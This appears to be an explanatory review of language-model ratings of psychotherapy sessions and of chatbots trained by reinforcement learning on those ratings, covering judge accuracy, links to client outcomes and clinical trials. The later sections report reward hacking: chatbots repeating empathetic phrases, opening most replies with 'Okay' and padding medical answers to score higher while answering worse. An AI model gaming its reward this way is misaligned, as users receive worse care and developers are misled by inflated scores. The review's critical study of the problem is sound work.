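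Classifiers like these need many human-coded examples. A language model can work from the scale's instructions, so researchers need human ratings mainly to check its ratings. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave six models from three companies the same instructions for rating empathy, rapport, disclosure and emotion. The models' overall ICCs with human raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, so the choice of model made fairly little difference. The human raters were trained students, not clinicians, and the ICCs are for averaged ratings, which makes them higher than they would be for single ratings. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) had several models work together to rate both MI and CBT, but in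 simulated training sessions.

### Sixty yes-or-no items

Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, tested language models on full-length sessions with real clients. The clients had serious mental illness, mostly schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, and each was offered eight hour-long sessions of CBT to help with their social lives. The sessions produced 318 usable recordings.

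The scale was related to the CTRS but written for psychosis, with ten categories of six items each. The researchers reduced every item to yes or no, and counted a technique as a yes if the therapist had rightly left it out. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the sessions, including ten that both rated. Cohen's kappa for those ten was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Pillai and colleagues tried three fairly small models that a clinic could run on its own computers, which keeps the transcripts private. They varied how many items the model received at once and whether it had to find evidence before answering. In the set-up they preferred, the model took one category at a time, extracted the relevant passages, compared them with each criterion and then answered. Its balanced accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the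 model's accuracy on items the experts answered yes and its accuracy on items they answered no. The model's kappa with the experts was 0.46, well below the experts' agreement with each other.

Even 0.72 is probably a little optimistic. The researchers compared 45 combinations of model and method on the same 30 sessions, so the top result is partly due to luck. Three runs of the winning set-up gave 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. Taking one category at a time isn't a general rule for getting the best results. A larger model did about as well (0.71, with a kappa of 0.50) when it answered all 60 items together and then revised its answers after a critique.

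The researchers preferred the smaller model partly because its share of yeses was within about one percentage point of the experts' share. That is useful for estimating a clinic's average. But wrong yeses and wrong noes can cancel out, so the score for a single session could still be well off.

Accuracy also varied widely between categories. The correlation between the model's answers and the experts' was 0.57 for social skills training, 0.40 for key cognitions and 0.36 for homework, but only 0.08 for guided discovery and for feedback. Huang and colleagues' human experts agreed least on guided discovery. The low correlation for feedback is more surprising, because those experts agreed on it fairly well.

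Some items were close to impossible to rate from the text the model received. One was whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic. Another was whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations, but the researchers had removed "um" and "uh" from the transcripts. Larger models might do better on guided discovery, but they couldn't recover the tone and hesitations missing from the transcripts.

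The system also writes suggestions for the therapist, which three mental health experts rated 4.6 out of 5 for being actionable. But when the experts compared two versions of the feedback, they barely agreed on which was more actionable (kappa of 0.15) and agreed no more than chance on which was clearer (−0.02). The study didn't test whether the suggestions changed anyone's therapy. In Weck and colleagues' trial, written feedback from human raters raised trainees' scores but had no detectable extra benefit for their patients.

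The meta-analyses found almost no relation between adherence and outcome in adults and only a small one in young people. They don't support the claim in Pillai and colleagues' introduction that adherence is "one of the strongest predictors of positive patient outcomes", for which the paper cites three general works on evidence-based practice. Competence, which the scale also partly measures, was more strongly related to outcome in some of the meta-analyses.

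### Telling CBT from supportive contact

Pillai and colleagues also ran their preferred set-up on 102 sessions from a separate randomised trial. A single therapist gave 13 clients CBT and nine others supportive contact, so differences between therapists couldn't explain differences in scores. The CBT sessions scored higher on average in all five categories of specific CBT skills, and the difference was significant in all but guided discovery, where the model's ratings were least accurate. Scores for social skills training also rose from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 6 in weeks seven and eight, when therapists following the manual teach those skills.

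A measure has known-groups validity if it separates groups known to differ in the quality it measures. This test is worth running because a model that had only learned to reward friendly or fluent therapists would probably fail it. But the test isn't hard to pass. CBT therapists set homework because the protocol requires it, so a program that searched for the word "homework" might separate them from other therapists quite well. Imel, Steyvers and Atkins (2014) could already tell types of therapy apart with software that sorted the words of a session into topics.

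Passing the test doesn't show that higher scores help clients. Similarly, a blood test can show which patients took a drug without showing that the drug works, or that a double dose works better. The paper reports no outcomes for either group, so the clients who had supportive contact may have improved just as much as the CBT clients. Even if the CBT clients had done better, that would be evidence for CBT over supportive contact, not evidence that a CBT session with 50 yeses helps more than one with 40. A supervisor would need to know the latter before trying to raise a CBT therapist's score.

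### Automated codes and outcomes in text-based CBT

To test whether scores are associated with improvement, researchers need outcomes for the same clients. *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) uses outcomes from an English service where therapists and patients type to each other in real time. Typed sessions suit automated coding unusually well because they need no transcription and have no tone of voice for a transcript to miss.

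The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* describes a neural network that learned to sort therapists' statements into 24 categories from nearly 300 transcripts that a psychologist had tagged. The researchers then applied the network to the whole service. They started with 17,572 patients and 90,934 sessions, and analysed 14,899 of the patients. The outcome measure was reliable improvement on depression and anxiety questionnaires, which patients filled in before every session.

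Patients whose therapists used more "change methods" (the cognitive and behavioural techniques of CBT) had greater odds of improving (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.17). More talk unrelated to therapy was associated with lower odds (odds ratio 0.89). Both associations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. If half of patients would otherwise improve, an odds ratio of 1.11 raises that share to just under 53%. Assuming that the ratio refers to a difference of one standard deviation in technique, it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06, the same as Power and colleagues' average for adherence. The match makes sense because the network measured how much therapists used the techniques, not how well.

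Ewbank and colleagues write that the findings support the principle that change methods help produce improvement. The findings are consistent with that principle, but patients' motivation or early improvement could also produce the association, as in the smaller studies. Problems outside therapy could also produce it, because a patient who is losing their housing may spend the session discussing that and also stay depressed.

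Confounding can also run in the opposite direction. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a study of a therapy chatbot, higher depression scores predicted a larger share of clinical technique over the following two weeks (standardised coefficient 0.26). If human therapists also do more with patients who are worse off, as Stiles argued, the association in the English service could understate the benefit. The sample size doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

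### Later studies

*Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2021) used a model trained on 340 annotated transcripts to code the messages of about 34,000 patients in text-based CBT. Patients who voiced more change talk were more likely to improve, and those who voiced more talk against change were less likely to. In the MI meta-analyses, by contrast, change talk had almost no relation to outcome. The 2021 study defined change talk more broadly, to include self-exploration, and patients who are recovering also have more change to talk about.

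*A deep learning quantification of patient specificity* (Hitchcock, Funk and colleagues, 2024) measured how specific patients were in 353,614 sessions with 65,030 patients from the same company's service. A patient who described Tuesday's argument, for example, was more specific than one who said the relationship was always bad. Specific answers during CBT exercises and homework review predicted slightly less depression at the end of treatment, even after the researchers controlled for initial symptoms, diagnosis and medication. But specific answers to questions about suicide risk predicted more depression, presumably because patients in danger have more to report, so a rater who rewarded specificity everywhere would also reward a sign of worse outcomes. The researchers caution that their data can't establish causes and that the quality of the CBT might explain the association.

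The largest of these studies comes from Talkspace, an American company whose therapists and clients exchange messages without having to be online at the same time. In *Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024) used software to code 20.6 million messages from 166,644 clients and 4,973 therapists. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software used 54 codes for therapists' methods and the topics discussed. The table shows how strongly all the codes together were related to each outcome.

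| Outcome | Multiple correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Client's satisfaction | 0.46 | 21% |
| Weeks in counselling | 0.43 | 18% |
| Change in depression | 0.13 | 1.7% |

The codes were far more informative about whether clients liked the service and stayed than about whether their depression improved. A Talkspace research director summed up the findings to Fierce Healthcare as "happier care, longer care, better care", but the evidence for "better" is much weaker than for the other two. Most of the researchers worked for Talkspace or for Lyssn, which sells the rating software.

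Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, used software to rate 2,974 sessions by 48 therapists at a university counselling centre. Clients improved more with therapists who used more open questions and reflections. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more questions and reflections did no better than the rest. Perhaps good therapists happen to ask more open questions, and teaching a weaker therapist to ask them would change little. Empathy, as the software measured it, was unrelated to improvement.

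Software finds stronger relations when it rates the client. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, found a correlation of −0.31 between how positive clients' language was and their overall distress across 751 sessions. Eberhardt and colleagues had a language model rate how engaged 155 patients were, mostly by their effort with homework and other work between sessions. More engaged patients had fewer symptoms at session 25 (r = −0.30). The researchers had chosen the scale's eight items partly for their correlation with symptoms, but the relation was still barely significant in patients whose data hadn't been used to choose them. The analysis didn't adjust for how ill patients were at the start, so less ill patients may have found the homework easier.

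### What scale adds

A sample the size of Hitchcock and colleagues' has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of just 0.011. The Talkspace sample is more than six times the 25,000 clients needed to test MI's technical hypothesis. Goldberg and colleagues' data implied that a dependable score for one therapist takes about 30 sessions, which software can rate with far less work than people can. Automated scoring would also make it cheaper to run a trial of competence feedback with the roughly 2,000 clients needed to detect a modest benefit.

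Averaging ratings over more sessions reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model can't detect guided discovery, it will still miss it after 30 sessions. With enough clients, even a slight bias from their motivation or early improvement becomes statistically significant.

An automated judge built to reproduce human ratings will correlate only weakly with client improvement, as the human ratings do. Suppose that competence ratings correlate at 0.17 with improvement, and that the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with those ratings. If the judge's scores add no information about improvement beyond the human ratings, they will correlate with improvement at 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Perfect agreement with the human ratings would raise this only to 0.17. Rating more sessions per client might raise it somewhat further.

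The alternative is to train a model to predict outcomes directly, without human ratings. *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes* (Hentati Isacsson, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 6,613 patients in a Swedish online CBT clinic, using messages from the first four weeks of treatment. The best text-only model predicted who would do well with a balanced accuracy of 60%. A simple formula based on the patients' symptom questionnaires reached 70%, and adding the text to the questionnaires gave 68%. The text model could process only about 500 word fragments per patient, from exchanges that averaged more than 3,000 words, so a current language model that processed the full exchanges might do better.

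## Experiments that train chatbots on therapy ratings

Developers can also use rating software to train a chatbot, since reinforcement learning needs only a score for each conversation. Huang and colleagues tried this with the CTRS. They spent less than four and a half hours training a small language model on scores from a model judge, and clinicians' average rating of its conversations rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because all the patients were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether people would feel better after talking to the chatbot.

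### How the training works

Each simulated patient starts as a written profile. One describes a man who feels worthless unless other people admire his projects and has just got stuck building a website. A language model plays him, with instructions to reveal his deeper worries only gradually. The researchers used software to expand an initial set of 106 profiles to about 13,000.

The chatbot in training plays the therapist. It and the patient exchange ten messages, five each, which Huang and colleagues consider roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reads the transcript and scores each CTRS item from 0 to 6. It also flags four kinds of safety failure: giving advice about medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or severe difficulty with daily life. The reward combines the two:

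reward = (sum of nine CTRS item scores ÷ 6) − 0.1 × number of safety failures

The chatbot has four separate conversations with each patient, and training favours its replies in the higher-scoring ones. Because the judge scores whole conversations, every word in a high-scoring one gets the same credit, even if it made no difference. The chatbot completed 17,920 conversations, at an estimated cost of about $700.

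The safety penalty may be smaller than it looks. If the reward is the sum of the nine items, as in the formula, one extra point for setting an agenda adds 0.17, while ignoring a suicidal patient subtracts only 0.1. Elsewhere Huang and colleagues describe the reward as an average, in which case the same penalty cancels out more than five extra points.

With the small penalty, training cut the average rate of safety failures from 0.38 to 0.13. When the researchers removed the penalty, training still raised the judge's skill score from 0.16 to 0.53, but the failure rate rose slightly, to 0.43. So a chatbot can get much better at CBT, as the CTRS measures it, without getting any better at responding to someone in danger.

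### The clinicians' ratings

Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors of the study, rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The skill scores in the table are fractions of the maximum, and the safety figures are the share of conversations with each failure.

| Clinicians' rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.04 | 0.48 |
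| Feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Pacing | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Key thoughts or behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Strategy for change | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average skill | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Failure to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failure to address difficulty with daily life | 0.8 | 0.4 |
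| Failure to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medication advice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average safety failure | 0.38 | 0.20 |

An average of 0.57 corresponds to about 38 points out of 66, just short of the usual pass mark of 40. The comparison is rough because the pass mark is for full sessions and the average leaves out two items. A clinician from outside the project rated 20 of the same conversations and found a similar improvement, from 0.19 to 0.69.

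The improvement is large, but the chatbot started from a low level. Its only instructions were two sentences telling it that it was a professional CBT therapist and should be colloquial and concise. Using software to improve these instructions, without training the model, raised the judge's score from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 after training. Larger models scored well without CTRS training, including GPT-5, which scored 0.76.

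The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' scores, almost the same as the 0.58 between the two clinicians. Its accuracy varied by item, with a correlation of 0.30 for agenda and 0.67 for collaboration. Model judges did worse in *StoryMI* (2026), which tested them on motivational interviewing dialogues. Their correlations with human raters were below 0.10 for empathy and adherence, even though the humans agreed well with one another on adherence. A developer can't assume that a model judge will work on a new scale just because one worked on the CTRS.

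Huang and colleagues also checked whether jargon could inflate the judge's scores. They took 320 conversations and inserted CBT phrases into two or three of the therapist's messages without improving the content. The average number of CBT phrases rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the messages longer didn't raise the score either. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of cheating, but the researchers tested only two tricks, both chosen in advance, whereas training generates thousands of variations and reinforces those that score well.

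When tested on human sessions, the judge gave an average score of 0.41 to 110 clinician-led sessions that other people had labelled high quality, and 0.13 to 23 low-quality ones. It can therefore tell good sessions from bad, but, puzzlingly, it also rated the trained chatbot well above the good clinicians. This is partly because those clinicians were practising MI, so they had no reason to set a CBT agenda or assign CBT homework.

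### The two items missing from the reward

Without items for guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, the reward gives a chatbot full credit on the nine remaining items even if it tells every patient what to conclude, as long as it does so warmly and with a clear agenda.

The chatbot still improved on both missing items, from 0.11 to 0.75 for guided discovery and from 0.07 to 0.63 for applying techniques. The gains were similar with two patient simulators that the researchers hadn't used in training. In examples they report, the trained chatbot asked questions such as "What else could this fear mean?" where the untrained one had only offered reassurance.

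This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the gains on the other nine items. The scores come from the model judge, and the human ratings that could confirm them are the ones the researchers considered too unreliable. In Pillai and colleagues' study, a different model's answers on guided discovery barely correlated with experts' answers. A halo effect could also have raised the judge's scores on every item.

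### Psychiatrists playing the patients

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind tested whether gains made with simulated patients carry over to people. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to conduct a first psychiatric interview, using a model judge's grades of simulated interviews as the reward. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each run with both the trained and the untrained model, and 15 other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview.

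The raters scored the trained model higher overall in 77% of the scenarios. Its average score for clinical skill was 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the untrained model. The psychiatrists who had played the patients also preferred it, so training had done more than fit the model to one judge's preferences.

Much of the improvement may come from longer interviews. The trained model typically sent 60 messages per interview, while the untrained model sent eight. The raters saw the largest gains in taking a medical history and reviewing physical symptoms, where asking more questions helps. They saw no significant gain in fostering the relationship, although the psychiatrists playing patients reported rapport-building more often with the trained model. Thoroughness is a reasonable goal for an intake interview, but a real patient in distress might quit well before an interview that long is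 finished.

In simulated conversations designed to provoke mistakes, the trained model still underestimated the urgency of an acute risk 13% of the time, down from 31%. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that it needs further safeguards before anyone tests it with real patients.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Chatbots readily learn shortcuts when a reward allows them. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that, early in training, repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving patients little information. The developers caught this because they read roughly 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

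In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in counselling. At the health company Sword Health, they trained a chatbot on a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies a clinical psychologist would prefer. The reward rose throughout training, but the chatbot's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

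By then about 60% of the chatbot's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Over 90% contained at least one of 20 habits that the researchers had identified as exploiting the reward. A psychologist comparing two replies would have no reason to object to "Okay", but someone who hears it in most replies might well conclude that nobody is listening.

The researchers reduced the problem by having another model look for and penalise such habits during training. The chatbot then finished at 3.80 on the benchmark, better than its best score without the penalties. Its reward was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the chatbot trained without penalties.

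A checklist has a different weakness, because a chatbot can skip the one thing that matters and make up the points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical chatbots whose reward added up points for meeting separate criteria. Two scores for the smaller model moved in opposite directions:

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the criteria for each question | 26.6 | 32.1 |
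| Appropriateness, on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training | 54.1 | 26.0 |

When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained chatbot wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. In another case, it gave more than 2,000 characters of other advice before telling the user to call an ambulance. A reminder to drink fluids received as much reward as a correct decision about urgency and was much easier to produce. The researchers could see this incentive before training. Naming an extra medical item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

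Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. Grouping the same criteria, and giving the chatbot credit only when it met every one in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of this method raised appropriateness to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but that was still far below the untrained model's score. Model judges produced both scores, though two judges that saw no criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

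Better judges reduce the problem but don't solve it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained medical models with a weak judge and a strong one. They then had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

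Yet when the capable models compared answers using the checklist, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of questions. Without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded correctness or leaving something out.

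The CTRS is probably harder to exploit than these checklists. Its items measure how well the therapist did something, and padding is less useful in a ten-message conversation. But the reward in Huang and colleagues' experiment is also a sum, so a good agenda can compensate for misunderstanding the patient. Their clinicians rated the conversations on the same items that the chatbot had trained on, plus the safety failures. A similar test in the medical studies would have shown an improvement. An easy additional check would be to ask clinicians which conversation they preferred overall, without showing them the CTRS.

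Some therapy rewards are cruder than the CTRS. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) bases part of the reward on how much simulated clients disclose, as measured by first-person pronouns and mentions of topics such as family and work. A client who keeps repeating "I ruined everything at work, I always do" would score well. *MIThinker* (2026) rewards a model for planning the same MI technique as a reference answer. This constraint makes the model less likely to develop strange habits, but it can't learn to do better than the reference.

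### Choosing the best of 16 conversations

Suppose that a developer generates 16 possible conversations with a client and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in outcome is

gain in outcome = r × 1.77

where r is the correlation between rating and outcome. With the 0.17 that Power and colleagues found for competence when they treated clients as separate cases, the gain is 0.30 standard deviations. That would move a typical client from the 50th percentile of outcomes to about the 62nd. With the 0.03 from studies that allowed for shared therapists, the gain is 0.05 standard deviations, and the client reaches the 52nd percentile.

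A developer would more likely use a model judge than a human rater. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.56 with human ratings and contain no other information about outcomes, the two gains shrink to 0.17 and 0.03.

These estimates depend on three further assumptions:

- The relation between rating and outcome is a straight line, even for unusually high ratings.
- Results from human therapists apply to chatbots.
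- The correlation between different clients also holds between possible conversations with one client. This is doubtful, because part of the 0.17 probably reflects clients' motivation, which is the same in all 16 conversations.

The gain is also measured in units of how much outcomes would vary among the 16 conversations. The effect of one conversation on a client's life is probably much smaller than the differences between clients, so the benefit in points on a depression questionnaire could be tiny.

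This kind of selection is easier to study with single replies than with whole conversations. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick out the counsellor's own reply from a set that also contained deliberately flawed ones. The benchmark covers six-session courses of CBT, which is an advance on ten-message dialogues, but it still treats the counsellor's reply as the right answer whether or not it helped the client.

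### Why training can weaken the correlation

Training may break the link between ratings and outcomes because it changes what the chatbot does, whereas picking the best of 16 conversations only selects from what it already does.

A hypothetical rating is the sum of two equally variable qualities: understanding the client, which helps, and ending messages with "Does that make sense?", which doesn't. Before training, the rating has a correlation of 0.71 with understanding. Picking the highest-rated of 16 conversations raises both qualities by about 1.25 standard deviations, so the client gets some benefit. A chatbot in training, however, can learn one quality without the other. If the catchphrase is easier to learn, it will account for most of the increase in the rating. The remaining differences between ratings may then be very weak evidence of differences in understanding.

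In human therapists, the two qualities may go together because both come from good training. A therapist who asks whether the client has understood usually wants to know the answer. A correlation among therapists who weren't trying to maximise the score is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a program is trained to maximise it.

The score changes in training are also much larger than the differences in the correlational studies. With one of the new patient simulators, the score of Huang and colleagues' chatbot rose from 0.16 to 0.62, an increase of almost seven times the standard deviation of its untrained scores. No correlational study shows whether the relationship with outcome stays linear over so large a change. Multiplying seven by 0.17, which gives an improvement in outcome of more than one standard deviation, is therefore not a reliable prediction.

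Training a chatbot on therapy ratings doesn't have to weaken the correlation between ratings and outcomes. If the easiest way to score well is to understand the patient, training will teach the chatbot to understand patients. But researchers can only tell whether it has done so by measuring patients' outcomes, not from the ratings.

### Studies that measured users

Few studies of language models in mental health have measured whether users benefit. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review, found that only four of 55 papers assessed treatment-related outcomes. More trials have appeared since, but most don't connect benefit to the quality of the conversation.

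The best-known of these trials tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms more than waiting did in all three areas. Users said they trusted Therabot about as much as a human professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

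This is much better evidence of benefit than any rating. However, comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show which part of it helped. Its CBT techniques may have worked, or users may have improved because they had something to talk to every day and expected to feel better. The trial measured symptoms and users' experiences, so we can't tell from it whether higher-rated conversations helped more. Therabot's developers also ran the trial. They have been cautious about releasing it, and Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that only participants in approved studies can use it.

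*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) came closer to linking ratings with outcomes. The researchers work for Limbic, a company that sells AI for mental health care, and they tested its "clinical reasoning layer", software that guides an ordinary language model through therapy. In a randomised experiment, 227 people had a session with an ordinary model, a model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Clinicians then rated the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which of the three had delivered each session.

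Models with the layer scored 43% higher than those without it, and higher than the human therapists. But users' ratings of the AI and the humans didn't differ significantly. Either the users missed something the clinicians could see, or the CTRS measures things that make little difference to the person in the session. A single session is too short to tell which, since the benefit of CBT mostly comes later.

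The researchers then analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. Higher exposure was also associated with higher quality ratings. These results are consistent with better conversations helping people, but the researchers did not assign exposure at random. The layer is most active during structured therapy exercises and least active during open chat, so the users with the most exposure were also those who did the most therapy. Some of them also had a human therapist at the time. A company press release on Business Wire gives the same recovery rates and says that Limbic's own researchers led the study.

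Randomised comparisons between digital treatments have had less impressive results. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) found that people used Limbic's app 2.4 times as much as digital CBT workbooks, but the two were equally effective over six weeks. A trial by So (2026) of internet CBT with AI assistance also found more participation but no significant difference in depression at seven weeks or three months.

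In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved by 2.7 points on a depression questionnaire, and people who used ChatGPT improved by 2.5. The therapy chatbot followed structured instructions based on an established treatment, so it would presumably score higher on a rating scale for that treatment. The added structure made little visible difference to users' depression scores, though this small feasibility trial could easily have missed a modest advantage.

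### Therapists and trained models

Therapists can ignore a rater's advice when it doesn't suit a patient, but reinforcement learning adjusts a chatbot to whatever scores the judge gives. Any mistake in the judge pushes the chatbot in the same direction thousands of times. The chatbot can also change within hours, while the Vanderbilt II therapists trained for a year.

Another difference is that a therapist who learns to say "Let's look at this together" too often will annoy a few dozen clients, while a chatbot with the same habit will repeat it to everyone who uses it.

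The contrast between language models and therapists is only partial. A language model learns a good deal about therapy from its original training data, and developers can limit how much reinforcement learning then changes it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested such a limit, but it restored appropriateness only when it was strict enough to stop the model from learning. Therapists, meanwhile, can follow a manual rigidly even when they should know better, as some did in the Minnesota trial.

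Chatbots are much easier to experiment on than therapists. Researchers can make two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they were trained on CTRS ratings, then assign users to them at random. This avoids the problems that arise when some therapists have easier caseloads, return to old habits or choose which recordings to submit. Therapy researchers have found it hard to make such a comparison with enough clients.

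A trial would need about 175 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and about 6,300 in each to detect a gain of 0.05. The larger number would be impractical for almost any trial of human therapists, but a popular app could recruit that many users. If Limbic had randomly divided its 8,920 users between two versions, it could have detected a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, provided everyone completed the final questionnaire.

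Many users wouldn't fill in the questionnaire, and this could bias the result. If the higher-rated version is also more pleasant to use, its unhappy users may stay long enough to answer, while unhappy users of the other version leave without answering. The better chatbot could then look worse because more of its unhappy users were counted. The researchers would have to follow up with everyone they had assigned, including people who stopped using the app after a day. They would also have to use a questionnaire that played no part in the training.
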